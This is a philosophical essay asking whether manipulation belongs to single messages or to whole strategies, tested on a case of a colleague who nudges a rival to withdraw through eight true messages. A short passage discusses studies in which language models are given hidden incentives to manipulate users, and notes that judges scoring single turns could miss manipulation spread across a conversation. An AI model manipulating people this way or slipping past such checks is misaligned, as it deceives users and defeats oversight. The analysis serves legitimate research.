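# Whether manipulation belongs to single conversational acts or to whole strategies

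## The question, and one conversation to test it on

Most people place manipulation somewhere between honest persuasion and force. Philosophers have defined it as influence that bypasses the target's reason, as trickery, and as pressure, but none of these definitions is generally accepted. Many of their examples are single acts, such as a guilt trip or a threat to sulk. But people also influence one another over days or weeks, through many small contributions to a conversation, and it is unclear whether a definition written for single acts covers such a series. Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, list among the open disputes whether manipulation is "an effect, an act, or an event". A related question is whether a series of messages can be manipulative even if none of the individual messages is.

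Some familiar examples of manipulation stretch over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics that a man might use on a woman who has other plans. Most could fit into one remark, but "a program of continually nagging" exists only as a series. *Introduction and overview of chapters* (Jongepier and Klenk 2022), which opens a collection on online manipulation, uses as its paradigm the plan by which Shakespeare's Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful. One step, putting a handkerchief in another man's luggage, would achieve nothing without the rest of the plan. A series with no lie in it is a better test than Iago's plan, because Iago deceives Othello as he goes and a critic can always point to the deception.

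### Vera and Tom

Vera and Tom work for the same firm, and both may apply for one vacant post as manager. Tom has put his name forward. Vera wants him to withdraw, and Tom does not know that she wants the post. Over two weeks she sends him eight messages, all of them true and polite:

1. She asks how he has been sleeping.
2. She tells him a true story about a manager who burned out.
3. She asks what he would miss if he worked longer hours.
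4. She praises the team he has now.
5. He mentions his daughter's exams, and she agrees that they matter.
6. She suggests that he list the pros and cons.
7. She mentions the deadline for withdrawing.
8. She asks whether he will withdraw.

Whether Vera manipulated Tom seems to depend on facts that are not in the messages, and six versions of the story vary those facts.

- *Planned.* Vera chose all eight messages, and their order, before she sent the first.
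- *Friendly.* The same words come from someone with no stake in the post, who would be just as content if Tom stayed in the running.
- *Midway.* Vera sends the first four messages out of ordinary interest in a colleague. Only then does she form the aim of getting him to withdraw, and she sends the other four to achieve it.
- *Interrupted.* Vera has the same plan as in the planned version but stops after message two, perhaps because another firm has offered her a job.
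- *Adaptive.* Vera has no script, only the rule of saying whatever will move Tom towards withdrawing. Given how Tom happens to answer, the rule produces these eight messages.
- *Scattered.* Eight colleagues send one message each. They have not coordinated, and none of them knows what the others wrote.

Tom reads the same eight texts in the planned, friendly, midway and adaptive versions. So anyone who considers the planned version manipulative but not the friendly one already accepts that the words alone do not determine whether a conversation is manipulative.

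The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example in which one rival for a job wrongs another in a single act. Jones is riding to an interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other, and he deliberately bumps a competing candidate out of the door just as it closes. He is not excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. Because Jones does everything in one push, a witness who knew his purpose could say at which moment he did wrong. If Vera wrongs Tom at all, she does it over a fortnight, and it is much harder to say when.

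### Move, sequence, plan and strategy

Vera is the influencer, the person who tries to change what someone else thinks, feels or does, and Tom is the target. A *move* is one contribution to the conversation, such as a message, a question or a request. The *sequence* is the series of moves people actually make, in order. A *plan* is an intention to reach a goal in several steps, which the planner has before finishing those steps.

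Plans and sequences don't always match. Interrupted Vera has a plan of eight steps but a sequence of only two moves. The friendly and scattered versions have a full sequence but no plan to get Tom out. Midway Vera's plan covers only the second half of her sequence, although she may well use what Tom told her in the first half, when she was asking as a colleague.

In the planned version, message five fits only if Tom brings up his daughter's exams, so Vera must know him well enough to predict that he will. If he talks about his pension instead, she has no scripted reply. She would then need a *strategy*, which is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible course of the conversation, including those that never happen.

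The term "strategy" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains it with a small game. Player 1 chooses U or D; player 2 sees the choice and then answers L or R. A strategy for player 2 must include an answer to each choice, so (L,R) means "L after U, R after D". Only one of the two answers is used in any one play of the game, but the other can still affect player 1's choice. If player 1 is convinced that player 2 would answer L to everything, she does best to choose U, and nobody sees what player 2 would have done after D.

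Conversations have the same feature on a larger scale. Suppose Tom can answer each message either warmly or coldly. Vera then faces one possible situation before message one, two before message two, four before message three, and 128 before message eight, which makes 255 in all. A complete strategy specifies what she would send in each of them, but the transcript shows what she sent in only eight. One influencer might have lied if Tom had turned cold, while another might have dropped the subject. If Tom stays warm, their transcripts can be identical.

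Adaptive Vera doesn't need to write out 255 answers, because her rule generates them as she goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm that tries out variations of content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as buying a product. It could settle on influences that everyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. Philosophers disagree about whether the algorithm manipulates anyone, since it lacks the intentions a person would have, whereas Vera does have the aim.

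An *innocuous move* is one that would not be manipulative if somebody made it alone, without the rest of the sequence or the plan behind it. All eight of Vera's messages seem to meet this definition. The most doubtful is the story about the burned-out manager, because true information can mislead by what it leaves out, and Vera tells no story about a manager who thrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even purely informational influence might be manipulative in this way. Still, a colleague who tells one true story over lunch has no duty to balance it with a cheerful one, so the message is innocuous when taken alone.

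We judge whether a move is innocuous in this sense by imagining the same words on their own, so a message Vera sent can pass the test and still be manipulative in the actual conversation. Her silence about her own interest in the post is harder to classify, because it lasts the whole fortnight and isn't contained in any one message.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that someone can manipulate by small steps may mean any of three things.

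They may mean that many small manipulations add up. This is the accumulation claim. *EvoEmo* (2025), a study of software agents that haggle over prices, describes how a buyer might resist a high-pressure tactic once but give way when the seller keeps applying it. The series is worse than any single use of the tactic, but each use already puts pressure on the buyer, so a critic who looked closely enough could find the fault in the individual moves.

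According to the context claim, a move can be manipulative solely because of what surrounds it. "Will you withdraw?" is ordinarily a plain question, but it may be manipulative as the last of eight messages from Vera, a secret rival who has spent two weeks turning Tom's mind to his sleep and his family. On this view, Vera's messages are innocuous on their own but some are manipulative in context, just as Jones's bump is wrong even though bumping is normal on a crowded train. The fault still lies in particular moves, but finding it requires reading each move together with its history and purpose.

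The stronger, non-compositional claim is that the whole can be manipulative though no move in it is, even when each move is judged in context. A *non-compositional property* is a property of a whole that is not settled by whether its parts, taken one at a time, have it. Contradiction is an example. "Ann is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Ann" are each free of contradiction, but they cannot all be true. If the last sentence is replaced with "Ann is taller than Carl", all three can be true, although each sentence is as consistent as before. A single sentence can also contradict itself ("Ann is taller than Ann"), just as a single message can be manipulative.

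We can distinguish the three claims by scoring each of Vera's messages 1 if it is manipulative in its full context and 0 if it is not. On the accumulation claim, some messages score 1, though they may be only slightly manipulative, and they make the series manipulative. On the context claim, messages that would score 00000000 if judged in isolation score something like 01000011 once the judge knows the history and the purpose. On the non-compositional claim, two series can both score 00000000, even with all the context counted, and only one of them be manipulative. Manipulation is non-compositional only on this third claim.

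The three claims are easy to confuse because they can often all describe the same example, such as nagging. One person might hold that every request carries a little illegitimate pressure, which accumulates. Another might say that the first request was fine but the tenth is manipulative because nine came before it. A third might insist that no request is manipulative, not even the tenth, and that only the series as a whole is. All three agree that nagging is manipulative. Deciding between them requires a series that still looks manipulative when neither the accumulation claim nor the context claim can explain why.

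The non-compositional claim needs a manipulative whole made of innocent parts, and neither version clearly has both. In the planned version, the whole is manipulative, but Vera sends every message to get Tom out of the running, so a defender of the context claim can say that this purpose taints each of them. In the scattered version, no colleague is steering Tom anywhere, and each message is as blameless in context as it is alone. But then it is doubtful whether the whole is manipulative, since it may be only a coincidence that happened to weigh on Tom's decision.

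The most similar published claim is about politics. Pham and colleagues discuss the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica promoted a youth movement called "Do So!" that urged people not to vote. The firm's chief executive said that the plan relied on Afro-Caribbean young people staying at home while Indo-Caribbean young people voted as their parents told them, and that this swung the result by about 6%. He was selling the firm's services when he said so, and Pham and colleagues consider the effect of such campaigns uncertain. Perhaps no individual voter lost much autonomy, but they argue that the electorate was still the target of "emergent manipulation", which does not reduce to the manipulation of individuals.

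This case has the right structure, but its parts are the people on the receiving end, whereas the parts of Vera's series are messages to one man. The campaign was also run by a firm with a client and an aim, and a critic can object to particular things the firm did, such as disguising its role. Pham and colleagues use the term "fragmented manipulation" for cases where a hidden centre spreads its influence through local go-betweens, but the scattered version has no centre. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt offer a closer parallel. As Jongepier and Klenk summarise their argument, when online systems maximise engagement, the resulting manipulation is emergent, and nobody can trace it to any individual's intentions. Philosophers have therefore defended the idea of manipulation without manipulative parts for crowds and for platforms, but that doesn't settle whether it also holds for eight messages to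 Tom.

### Why the answer matters

Blame is the most immediate reason. If the wrong lies in the plan, Vera is at fault in the interrupted version, even though Tom received only a kind question and a true story. If the wrong lies only in the finished series, she has not manipulated him there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires only the aim of getting others to do what one wants and recklessness about the means. That would cover adaptive Vera, who sends whatever works, but not the eight colleagues. If the scattered series is still manipulative, nobody is to blame for it.

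Suppose Tom withdraws, Vera gets the post, and a month later he learns that she had wanted it all along. He rereads her messages for something to hold against her. Vera can defend each message separately, since she did ask how he was sleeping, the manager did burn out, and the deadline was real. If manipulation belongs to single acts, Tom has to find a message where this defence fails, but if it belongs to the series, he can accept everything she says about each message and still have a complaint.

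Anyone who judges recorded conversations faces the same problem, and researchers who study language models (AI systems that produce text) have already had to choose a unit of judgement. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in conversations with such models, instructs the judge to list the strategies in each turn of the dialogue. The judge then scores fifteen kinds of manipulation, from fabrication to false urgency, and must support every score above zero with a sentence from the dialogue. Planned Vera fabricates nothing, and her deadline is real. "Tactical deception", one of the fifteen kinds, covers hidden intentions and would fit her well, but any sentence the judge could quote against her also occurs in the friendly version.

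*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) instead applies the label to the whole conversation. In its manipulative conditions, the researchers give the model a hidden incentive that lasts throughout the conversation. At each turn, the model is given three tactics and may use one or none, so a conversation the study classes as manipulative can include turns without any tactic. This classification is an experimental design choice and is not evidence that the tactic-free turns, or the conversations as wholes, are manipulative.

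*EvoEmo* calls for safety checks that cover the entire dialogue. All three claims support that advice, but they lead to different checks. If small manipulations add up, the checker can score each message and total the scores. If context makes the difference, the checker has to read each message with its history and, where possible, its purpose. If manipulation is non-compositional, a checker could judge all eight messages correctly in this way, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still miss what Vera did.

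## What the definitions of manipulation say about a series of moves

Philosophers who define manipulation rarely say how long the thing they are defining lasts. Some define an act, others an attempt, a process or a trait of character. Several speak only of "influence", which could be one remark or a month of remarks. On an *act-based account*, manipulation is a property of individual acts of influence, so Vera manipulated Tom only if at least one of her messages was manipulative. If manipulation is a property of attempts or processes, she may have manipulated him over the fortnight even if no single message was manipulative.

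Each of the eight messages is innocuous on its own, so it is more useful to apply the definitions with Vera's plan in mind. The questions are then whether any single message meets a definition and whether the eight together do.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. On their definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the target isn't consciously aware of how someone is influencing him and couldn't easily become aware of it.

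Vera hides little in any single message. Tom reads every text, and he would probably notice that the story about the burned-out manager unsettled him. But he doesn't see that the messages belong together and that Vera may want the post herself. So the definition fits the series much better than it fits any one message. Alan Strudler's 2005 version refers to a series explicitly. He thinks someone manipulates a person if they change the person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Vera's messages form such a chain if Tom would have stayed in the running had he seen how they fitted together.

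Vera never mentions her interest in the post, but it is hard to attribute this omission to a particular message. Attributing it to every message seems wrong, because people who ask a colleague how he is sleeping don't normally declare their career plans first. Message eight is a better candidate. In the working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin proposes a Transparency Norm, which forbids people to hide their intentions in dealing with someone when those intentions are relevant to that person's own intentions or interests. Vera's interest in the post is plainly relevant when she asks Tom whether he will withdraw.

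Suppose, however, that Tom withdraws after message seven, before Vera asks. Her influence was just as hidden, even though there is no message eight. We could move the fault back to message seven, but Tom might have withdrawn before that one too. A single sentence at the start, such as "I may apply for this as well", would have removed the concealment from the whole conversation. This suggests that Vera conceals one thing for a fortnight, and the concealment belongs to the conversation more than to any message in it.

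The other half of the definition, that Tom couldn't easily have become aware of the influence, depends on more than the messages. He could have asked Vera whether she was applying. If she would have told him the truth, her aim was easy to discover and the influence may not count as hidden, but if she would have lied, it probably does. Because Tom never asks, two people could send him the same eight messages, and only the one who would have lied would be manipulating him.

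Gregory Whitfield (2020) defines "an act of manipulation" as an intentional attempt to make someone want, intend or do something other than what the influencer thinks that person wants or intends, using "methods that obscure and render deniable" the influencer's intentions. Vera knows that Tom wants the post and is trying to change that. She makes her intention deniable by dividing the attempt into eight polite messages. Only message eight comes close to being an attempt on its own, and it is the most open of the eight. So although "act" suggests something short, Whitfield's "act" has to be able to last a fortnight if it is to include what Vera does.

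Radim Belohrad's version applies more easily to single messages. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. When planned Vera asks how Tom is sleeping, she is already presenting herself as merely a concerned colleague. Gorin describes a similar deception that takes only one remark. Carlos, who wants his boss to like him after a poor performance review, tells her that her reorganisation was brilliant. He believes this, but he would have said it even if she had done badly. He deceives her only about why he is praising her. If that is enough for manipulation, Vera's sincere praise of Tom's team could also be manipulative on its own, apart from the rest of the series.

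The usual objection to all these versions is that some manipulators hide nothing. Gorin imagines a recovering alcoholic competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague keeps drinking in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he is open about wanting her to relapse. After a stressful event she starts drinking, misses work and loses the promotion. The case is close to that of Vera and Tom, but without the concealment. The colleague also works in steps, tempting her many times and waiting for a moment when she is weak enough to give in.

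### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks he has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. These ideals are the ones the influencer holds for the target, just as a lie is a statement the liar himself believes to be false. Someone who sincerely gives terrible advice is therefore not manipulating.

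The story leaves open what Vera thinks would be good for Tom. If she believes that he would be miserable as a manager and that his health and family should decide the matter, Noggle would regard most of what she does as a kind of counselling, even though she stands to gain. Her silence about being a rival may be an exception, because Noggle also counts deliberate omissions of relevant information as manipulative, so it matters whether she thinks Tom ought to know.

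Suppose instead that Vera expects Tom to do the job well and is trying to make the drawbacks look larger than they are. Noggle describes a couple, Jack and Jill, deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because he hopes anxiety will make her give in. He manipulates her with one remark, which is easy to fault because her job has nothing to do with the holidays. But everything Vera brings up is relevant to Tom's decision, so if she misleads him, she does so through the combined effect of her remarks.

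Noggle's definition can classify a single message differently from the series it belongs to. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Vera thinks health and family should count for 50% of Tom's decision. At the start they count for 30%, and she expects each of her first five messages to add ten percentage points. The first two would bring him to her ideal of 50%, and the next three would take him to 80%. If we consider only the step itself, message one moves Tom towards Vera's ideal for him, which Noggle would call "non-rational counselling". If we consider where she means to stop, it begins an attempt to lead him astray. The definition doesn't tell us which of these intentions to use, and it is a further question whether a step in a manipulative plan is itself manipulative.

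At least one of Noggle's own examples makes sense only as a series. The students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he took a step towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Conditioning him required them to look up many times and ignore him in between, so Noggle is counting a pattern as manipulative. Several people produced this pattern, although they conspired, unlike Tom's eight colleagues in the scattered version.

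Barnhill's workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, starts from Noggle's definition but requires the influencer to succeed. On her definition, a manipulator directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the manipulator's ideals, in a way that typically isn't in the person's interest or probably isn't on this occasion. Her 2014 published definition is very similar but doesn't specify whose ideals count. Vera, interrupted after two messages, may have acted manipulatively by Noggle's standard, but by Barnhill's she hasn't manipulated Tom if he was unaffected.

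Some of Barnhill's examples involve a series of remarks. In one, a father thinks his daughter should save her money instead of going to Brazil. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, the daughter has embezzled money, and he tells her repeatedly that she should return it. Barnhill counts only the first case as manipulation, because there the father causes guilt that he himself considers excessive. She looks at the state the target ends up in rather than at repetition, and several remarks can produce that state when no single one would have been enough. Tom's worries about his family could become excessive in this way.

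She also suggests a more intuitive formulation, part of which describes a sequence: some manipulators first change the situation so that a normally harmless trait becomes a weakness, then make the target give in to it. One of her examples is a member of Congress who buries her audience in acronyms and unfamiliar programmes, then shows them an alarming chart that seems to make sense of everything. The chart works because the audience is already confused. Vera may be doing something similar. Caring about a daughter's exams is normally harmless, but messages three to five may make it a weakness while Tom is deciding. When Vera then mentions the deadline and asks for his answer, he may be thinking mostly about what he could lose.

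Noggle revised his view in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his Mistake Account holds that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, which covers trickery, or an akratic choice (a choice against one's better judgement), which covers manipulative pressure.

If Tom makes a mistake, he makes it in his final deliberation. He might overestimate the risk of burning out, or give Vera's opinion the weight he would give a disinterested friend's. All eight messages contribute to that one mistake, and no single message need have tipped him, so it is natural to apply the Mistake Account to the series as a whole. It is also possible that Tom weighs everything correctly and would have withdrawn even if he had known Vera's aim. In that case her influence didn't operate through a mistake, so it wasn't manipulation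 on this account, even though her plan was the same.

### Pressure and weakness

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their example of a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, though it would be awkward. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option but takes it to have a better relationship with the doctor.

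Vera puts very little pressure of this kind on Tom. The deadline is real, and she doesn't threaten to be hurt or to withdraw her friendship. At most, after two weeks of friendly messages, Tom may feel a little awkward about rejecting the suggestion in message eight. So neither the individual messages nor the series looks manipulative on a pressure account. Vera could still be manipulating Tom, because most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure think that manipulation can take other forms too.

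Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) write that an attempt to influence someone "takes on a manipulative character" when the influencer is no longer mainly trying to convince the other person in good faith and instead puts calculated pressure on them. An attempt can therefore begin honestly and become manipulative later, and judging each act separately would miss that change.

Joel Rudinow (1978) defines attempted manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. He first lists pressure as a third means, but then treats it as manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness that will make the target unable to resist.

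Barnhill retells Rudinow's example of a wife who seduces her husband so that he will miss his weekly poker game. She immediately admits what she is doing, so Rudinow can call this manipulation only under the part of his definition about weakness. Either part might apply to Vera. She deceives Tom if keeping quiet about the post counts as deception, and she plays on a weakness if she thinks of his concern for his family as one. Barnhill lists tender-heartedness among the traits that people regard as weaknesses and that guilt trips exploit. Rudinow defines an attempt without saying how many moves it may contain, so the series can fit his definition even if no single message does.

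### Nagging and the tenth request

A teenager who asks once for a new phone isn't nagging, but one who asks every day for two weeks is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nagging is a problem for accounts based on hidden influence or trickery. The parent knows what the teenager wants and needn't have any false beliefs about it. Pressure accounts do better, because a parent who refuses faces more requests.

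Trickery accounts might also cover nagging if they count faulty intentions. Michael Cholbi (2014) argues that ego depletion, the wearing down of someone's resistance to temptation, can lead targets of manipulation to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. A parent who has said no nine times may be in that condition. But this explanation relies on repetition as much as the pressure explanation does. Anyone who counts nagging as manipulation therefore accepts that a pattern can make the difference between manipulation and an ordinary request. The requests must actually be repeated, because a teenager who plans to ask every day but gets the phone on the first day hasn't nagged.

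A defender of an act-based account can reply, with some justification, that the tenth request is itself a manipulative act. By day ten the parent expects another refusal to bring an eleventh request, so the tenth request carries a small threat that the first did not. Acts can also have properties because of what came before them. If someone pays a bill twice, the second payment is an overpayment, although it is for the same amount as the first.

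But the tenth request isn't manipulative "by itself" in the sense the reply needs, because the same words on day one would have been harmless. Having nine requests before it isn't enough to make it manipulative either. If ten children each ask a parent once, the tenth child isn't nagging. A grandfather with a failing memory who asks the same question ten times, each time as if it were the first, isn't manipulating anyone. To pick out the manipulative tenth request, we have to say that the same person asked before, remembers the refusals and is asking again to wear the parent down, which amounts to describing the whole series and applying that description to its latest request.

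The reply also doesn't account well for the first nine requests. If the parent gives in on day ten, the requests on days two to nine did much to bring that about. If she had given in on day seven, the defender would presumably have picked out the seventh request, although the teenager was doing the same thing on both days. It would be more natural to say that he was nagging throughout and that the later requests were manipulative because they were part of the nagging.

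So the tenth request may be a manipulative act, but we can recognise it as one only if we know the pattern. This supports the context claim but not the stronger, non-compositional one, because the series contains at least one move that we can fault in context. Nagging also differs from what Vera does, since only one of her eight messages asks Tom to withdraw. A theorist who explains nagging by saying that each request makes refusing harder can accept that some series are manipulative and still have no objection to hers.

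### Reasons, carelessness and character

In a 2018 paper, Moti Gorin described manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, influence tracks reasons when the influencer is guided by what the target really has reason to do. Gorin's earlier paper, *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), argued that someone can manipulate by giving only good reasons or sound arguments. In his example, James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that only God's existence gives him a reason to go on living. James finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them, intending that Jacques will accept them and kill himself, which he does. James doesn't interfere with Jacques's ability to think calmly or exploit any bias in his reasoning.

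Vera's influence doesn't track Tom's reasons either, if she would have sent the same messages whether or not withdrawing was right for him. If withdrawing does turn out to be right, Gorin calls that "normative luck". In message six, Vera suggests a list of pros and cons, which would normally help Tom find out what he has reason to do and act on it. The list could even persuade him to stay. But she suggests it after five messages that mostly supply entries for one side, and those messages were never meant to help him respond to his reasons.

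Gorin defines a process, but he is willing to call its steps manipulative too. In the working draft, he imagines someone who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and spends the time until then gaining the target's trust by giving sensible advice, constructing sound arguments and making true claims that are easy to check. Gorin thinks that if the target later read the plotter's journal, he could reasonably conclude that the good advice had itself been manipulation. So Gorin defends the context claim here, and the separate steps are no longer innocent once the plot is known. The comparison with Vera is imperfect, because she isn't preparing a lie.

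Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to his own reasons, so that he does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. If withdrawing is best for Tom because the new post would bore him, but he withdraws out of an inflated fear of burning out, Vera could have manipulated him into the right decision.

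For Michael Klenk (2022), carelessness is enough for manipulation, even if the influencer doesn't aim at bad reasoning. She is careless if she uses a method to influence another person while disregarding whether it reveals reasons for that person to do, think or feel what she wants. Vera's eight true messages can each reveal a reason, since burnout, family time and a good team are all things Tom has reason to consider. But she took no care over the selection, and together the messages can give a lopsided picture. So her method may be acceptable if we examine one message at a time and careless if we examine how she chose them. A critic could answer that she was careless each time, because she would have sent any message that worked, a point that is clearest for adaptive Vera.

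Marcia Baron (2003) describes manipulativeness as a character trait, which lasts much longer than a conversation. She considers it a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess in something that people should do to the right degree. Manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, or do it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. People at the opposite extreme hold back when they should step in, for instance when someone is about to drive home drunk. Baron's account can't be used directly to judge one message or a fortnight of messages, because neither is a character trait, but it can be used to judge Vera if she often treats colleagues this way.

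To apply a definition of the vice to Vera's conversation, we would need a further principle, such as that people manipulate when they do what a manipulative person typically does. Using excess as the test also has a problem. The Encyclopedia describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that they are unwelcome. He is trying too hard to influence her, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. His excess is persistence, as it is in nagging, so the case again shows that persistence alone isn't enough for manipulation.

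### Views without a strict definition

Felicia Ackerman (1995) doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation. She thinks the concept has "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that certain combinations of features amount to manipulation, but there is no sharp way to say which. Barnhill lists sixteen features from Ackerman's paper, among them subtlety, indirect means, ulterior motives, omission of information and making it awkward for the target to refuse. Some of these are easier to find in Vera's series than in any one message. We can't call a question about sleep indirect until we know where the conversation is going.

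Shlomo Cohen developed this kind of view at book length in 2025. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks manipulation is a cluster concept, so that cases belong to it by resembling clear examples more or less closely. At its centre is the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. Six features make the metaphor more fitting:

- The influencer intends to influence the target in this mechanical way.
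- She gets into the target's head.
- She exploits his psychological vulnerabilities.
- She isn't transparent.
- Her influence has effects that he doesn't want.
- She departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Message one has at most a few of these features. Vera sends it as part of a plan to work on Tom, and he doesn't know why she is asking. But colleagues often ask such things, and answering does him no harm. Over the whole fortnight, she also learns what worries him, returns to it repeatedly and goes well beyond what he would expect of a colleague. If he withdraws, he loses a chance he wanted. The series resembles a clear case of manipulation much more closely than message one does. Cohen doesn't think there is a sharp boundary between the two, which will make it harder to say when the series became manipulative.

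Cohen and Noggle have also taken part in a debate about their books. De Marco and Davies's editorial for the Journal of Practical Ethics, *Manipulation*, announced an issue for September 2026 in which each philosopher presents his view and responds to the other's. Four other authors are due to comment in March 2027. Noggle's opening paper discusses the four main elements of the Mistake Account, according to the journal's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026). Cohen's *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* challenges the common assumption that manipulation is inherently a moral problem. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, occurs in every case. He also thinks people need manipulation as a "social lubricant", for instance to overcome psychological barriers when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse.

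This disagreement affects what Tom can conclude if the series counts as manipulation. Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, so on his view Tom can object simply because Vera manipulated him. If Cohen is right, Tom also has to say what was wrong with this particular case. He could point to Vera's concealment or her use of his worries about his family, and both complaints concern the fortnight more than any single message.

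### The verdicts on planned Vera

The table assumes that Vera wants Tom to give the drawbacks more weight than she thinks they deserve, that she would have hidden her interest in the post if he had asked, and that her messages succeed.

| Account | What it defines | A single message | All eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Influence | Mostly not manipulative, since Tom sees how it affects him | Manipulative |
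| Whitfield | An attempt, which he calls an act | Unclear; only message eight resembles an attempt | Manipulative |
| Noggle, 1996 | An attempt, which he calls an action | Depends on whether the step or the final aim counts | Manipulative |
| Barnhill | Successful influence | Usually too weak | Manipulative if it harms Tom's interests |
| Mistake Account (Noggle, 2025) | Influence that operates by a mistake | Unclear if the messages cause the mistake jointly | Manipulative if Tom makes a mistake |
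| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Influence | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, or barely |
| Rudinow | An attempt | Unclear | Manipulative if silence is deception or his worry a weakness |
| Gorin | A process | Probably manipulative | Manipulative |
| Klenk | Influence by a careless method | Depends on what counts as the method | Manipulative |
| Baron, 2003 | A character trait | No direct verdict | No direct verdict |
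| Ackerman; Cohen | Influence, by its combination of features | Weak resemblance at most | Strong resemblance |

Gorin's account applies to sequences unchanged, because a process can have many steps. Ackerman's and Cohen's views do too, because a series can have the features they list. Noggle's 1996 definition and those of Whitfield and Rudinow also apply unchanged if one attempt can take two weeks, which fits how people ordinarily use the word "attempt". The same goes for the hidden-influence account, Barnhill's definition and the Mistake Account, because several messages can together hide an aim or cause a mistake. Pressure accounts cover some sequences, such as nagging, but not Vera's.

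To apply Klenk's account, we must decide whether the method is the single message or the way Vera selects her messages. To apply Baron's, we need a principle that connects a person's character with a particular conversation. None of these philosophers offers a *plan-based account*, on which manipulation is primarily a property of plans, and acts are manipulative only because they carry out manipulative plans. Those who define attempts come closest, since the plan behind Vera's eight messages makes them one attempt.

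## Whether a plan makes each of its steps manipulative

Someone who thinks that only single acts can be manipulative has a good answer to the case of Vera and Tom. They can say that Vera's messages look harmless only because we leave out why she sent them. She asked Tom how he was sleeping because she wanted him to withdraw, and a question asked for that purpose is already a manipulative act. If so, the plan makes every message manipulative, and we don't need to look for a manipulative whole beyond the messages. This is called the inheritance argument because it holds that each step inherits its character from the plan it serves.

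The argument needs two premises: that whether an act of influence is manipulative depends on the intention behind it, and that someone who carries out a plan takes every step with the intention of reaching the plan's goal. Suppose again that the Vera who has a plan wants Tom to give the drawbacks of the job more weight than she thinks they deserve. Then she already has a manipulative intention when she sends the first message, so that message is manipulative.

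### From the aim to the single step

The best support for the premise about intention is in Noggle's 1996 paper. He points out that the same technique can be manipulation or counselling, depending on what the person using it is trying to do. A psychologist may use conditioning to give a patient desires that fit what the patient thinks she has reason to do. Noggle calls that therapy, whereas someone who conditions her to want what she thinks she has no reason to do is manipulating her. A list of manipulative techniques therefore couldn't distinguish the two cases.

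Noggle also describes a remark that looks harmless. Two people at a dinner are competing for the affection of a third. One is a chemist who annoys the third person by brooding on his work at the table. His rival mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing it will start him brooding. The finding is relevant to his work, and he may even be grateful to hear of it. Noggle still counts the remark as manipulative, because the rival means to distract the chemist from what she thinks matters to him that evening.

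So an innocuous move can be manipulative because of its aim. But the remark at dinner achieves its aim by itself, whereas a question about sleep can't get Tom to withdraw. At most it prepares him for other messages, and it is less obvious that a preparatory step is manipulative because the plan is.

Judges have faced a similar question about crime. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Aikens v. Wisconsin* (1904) concerned Milwaukee newspaper managers who combined against a rival paper after it raised its advertising rates by about 25%. They agreed to raise their own rates correspondingly for advertisers who paid the rival's new rate, and to keep the old price for those who refused. They argued that they had only declined to make certain contracts, which anyone may do. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that even the most innocent act "may be made a step in a criminal plot", and that its innocence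 doesn't stop the law from punishing the plot.

Later in the same court term, in *Swift and Company v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered an alleged scheme by meat dealers to monopolise their trade, partly by agreeing not to bid against each other for cattle. The dealers objected that the separate acts were lawful. Holmes answered that "the plan may make the parts unlawful."

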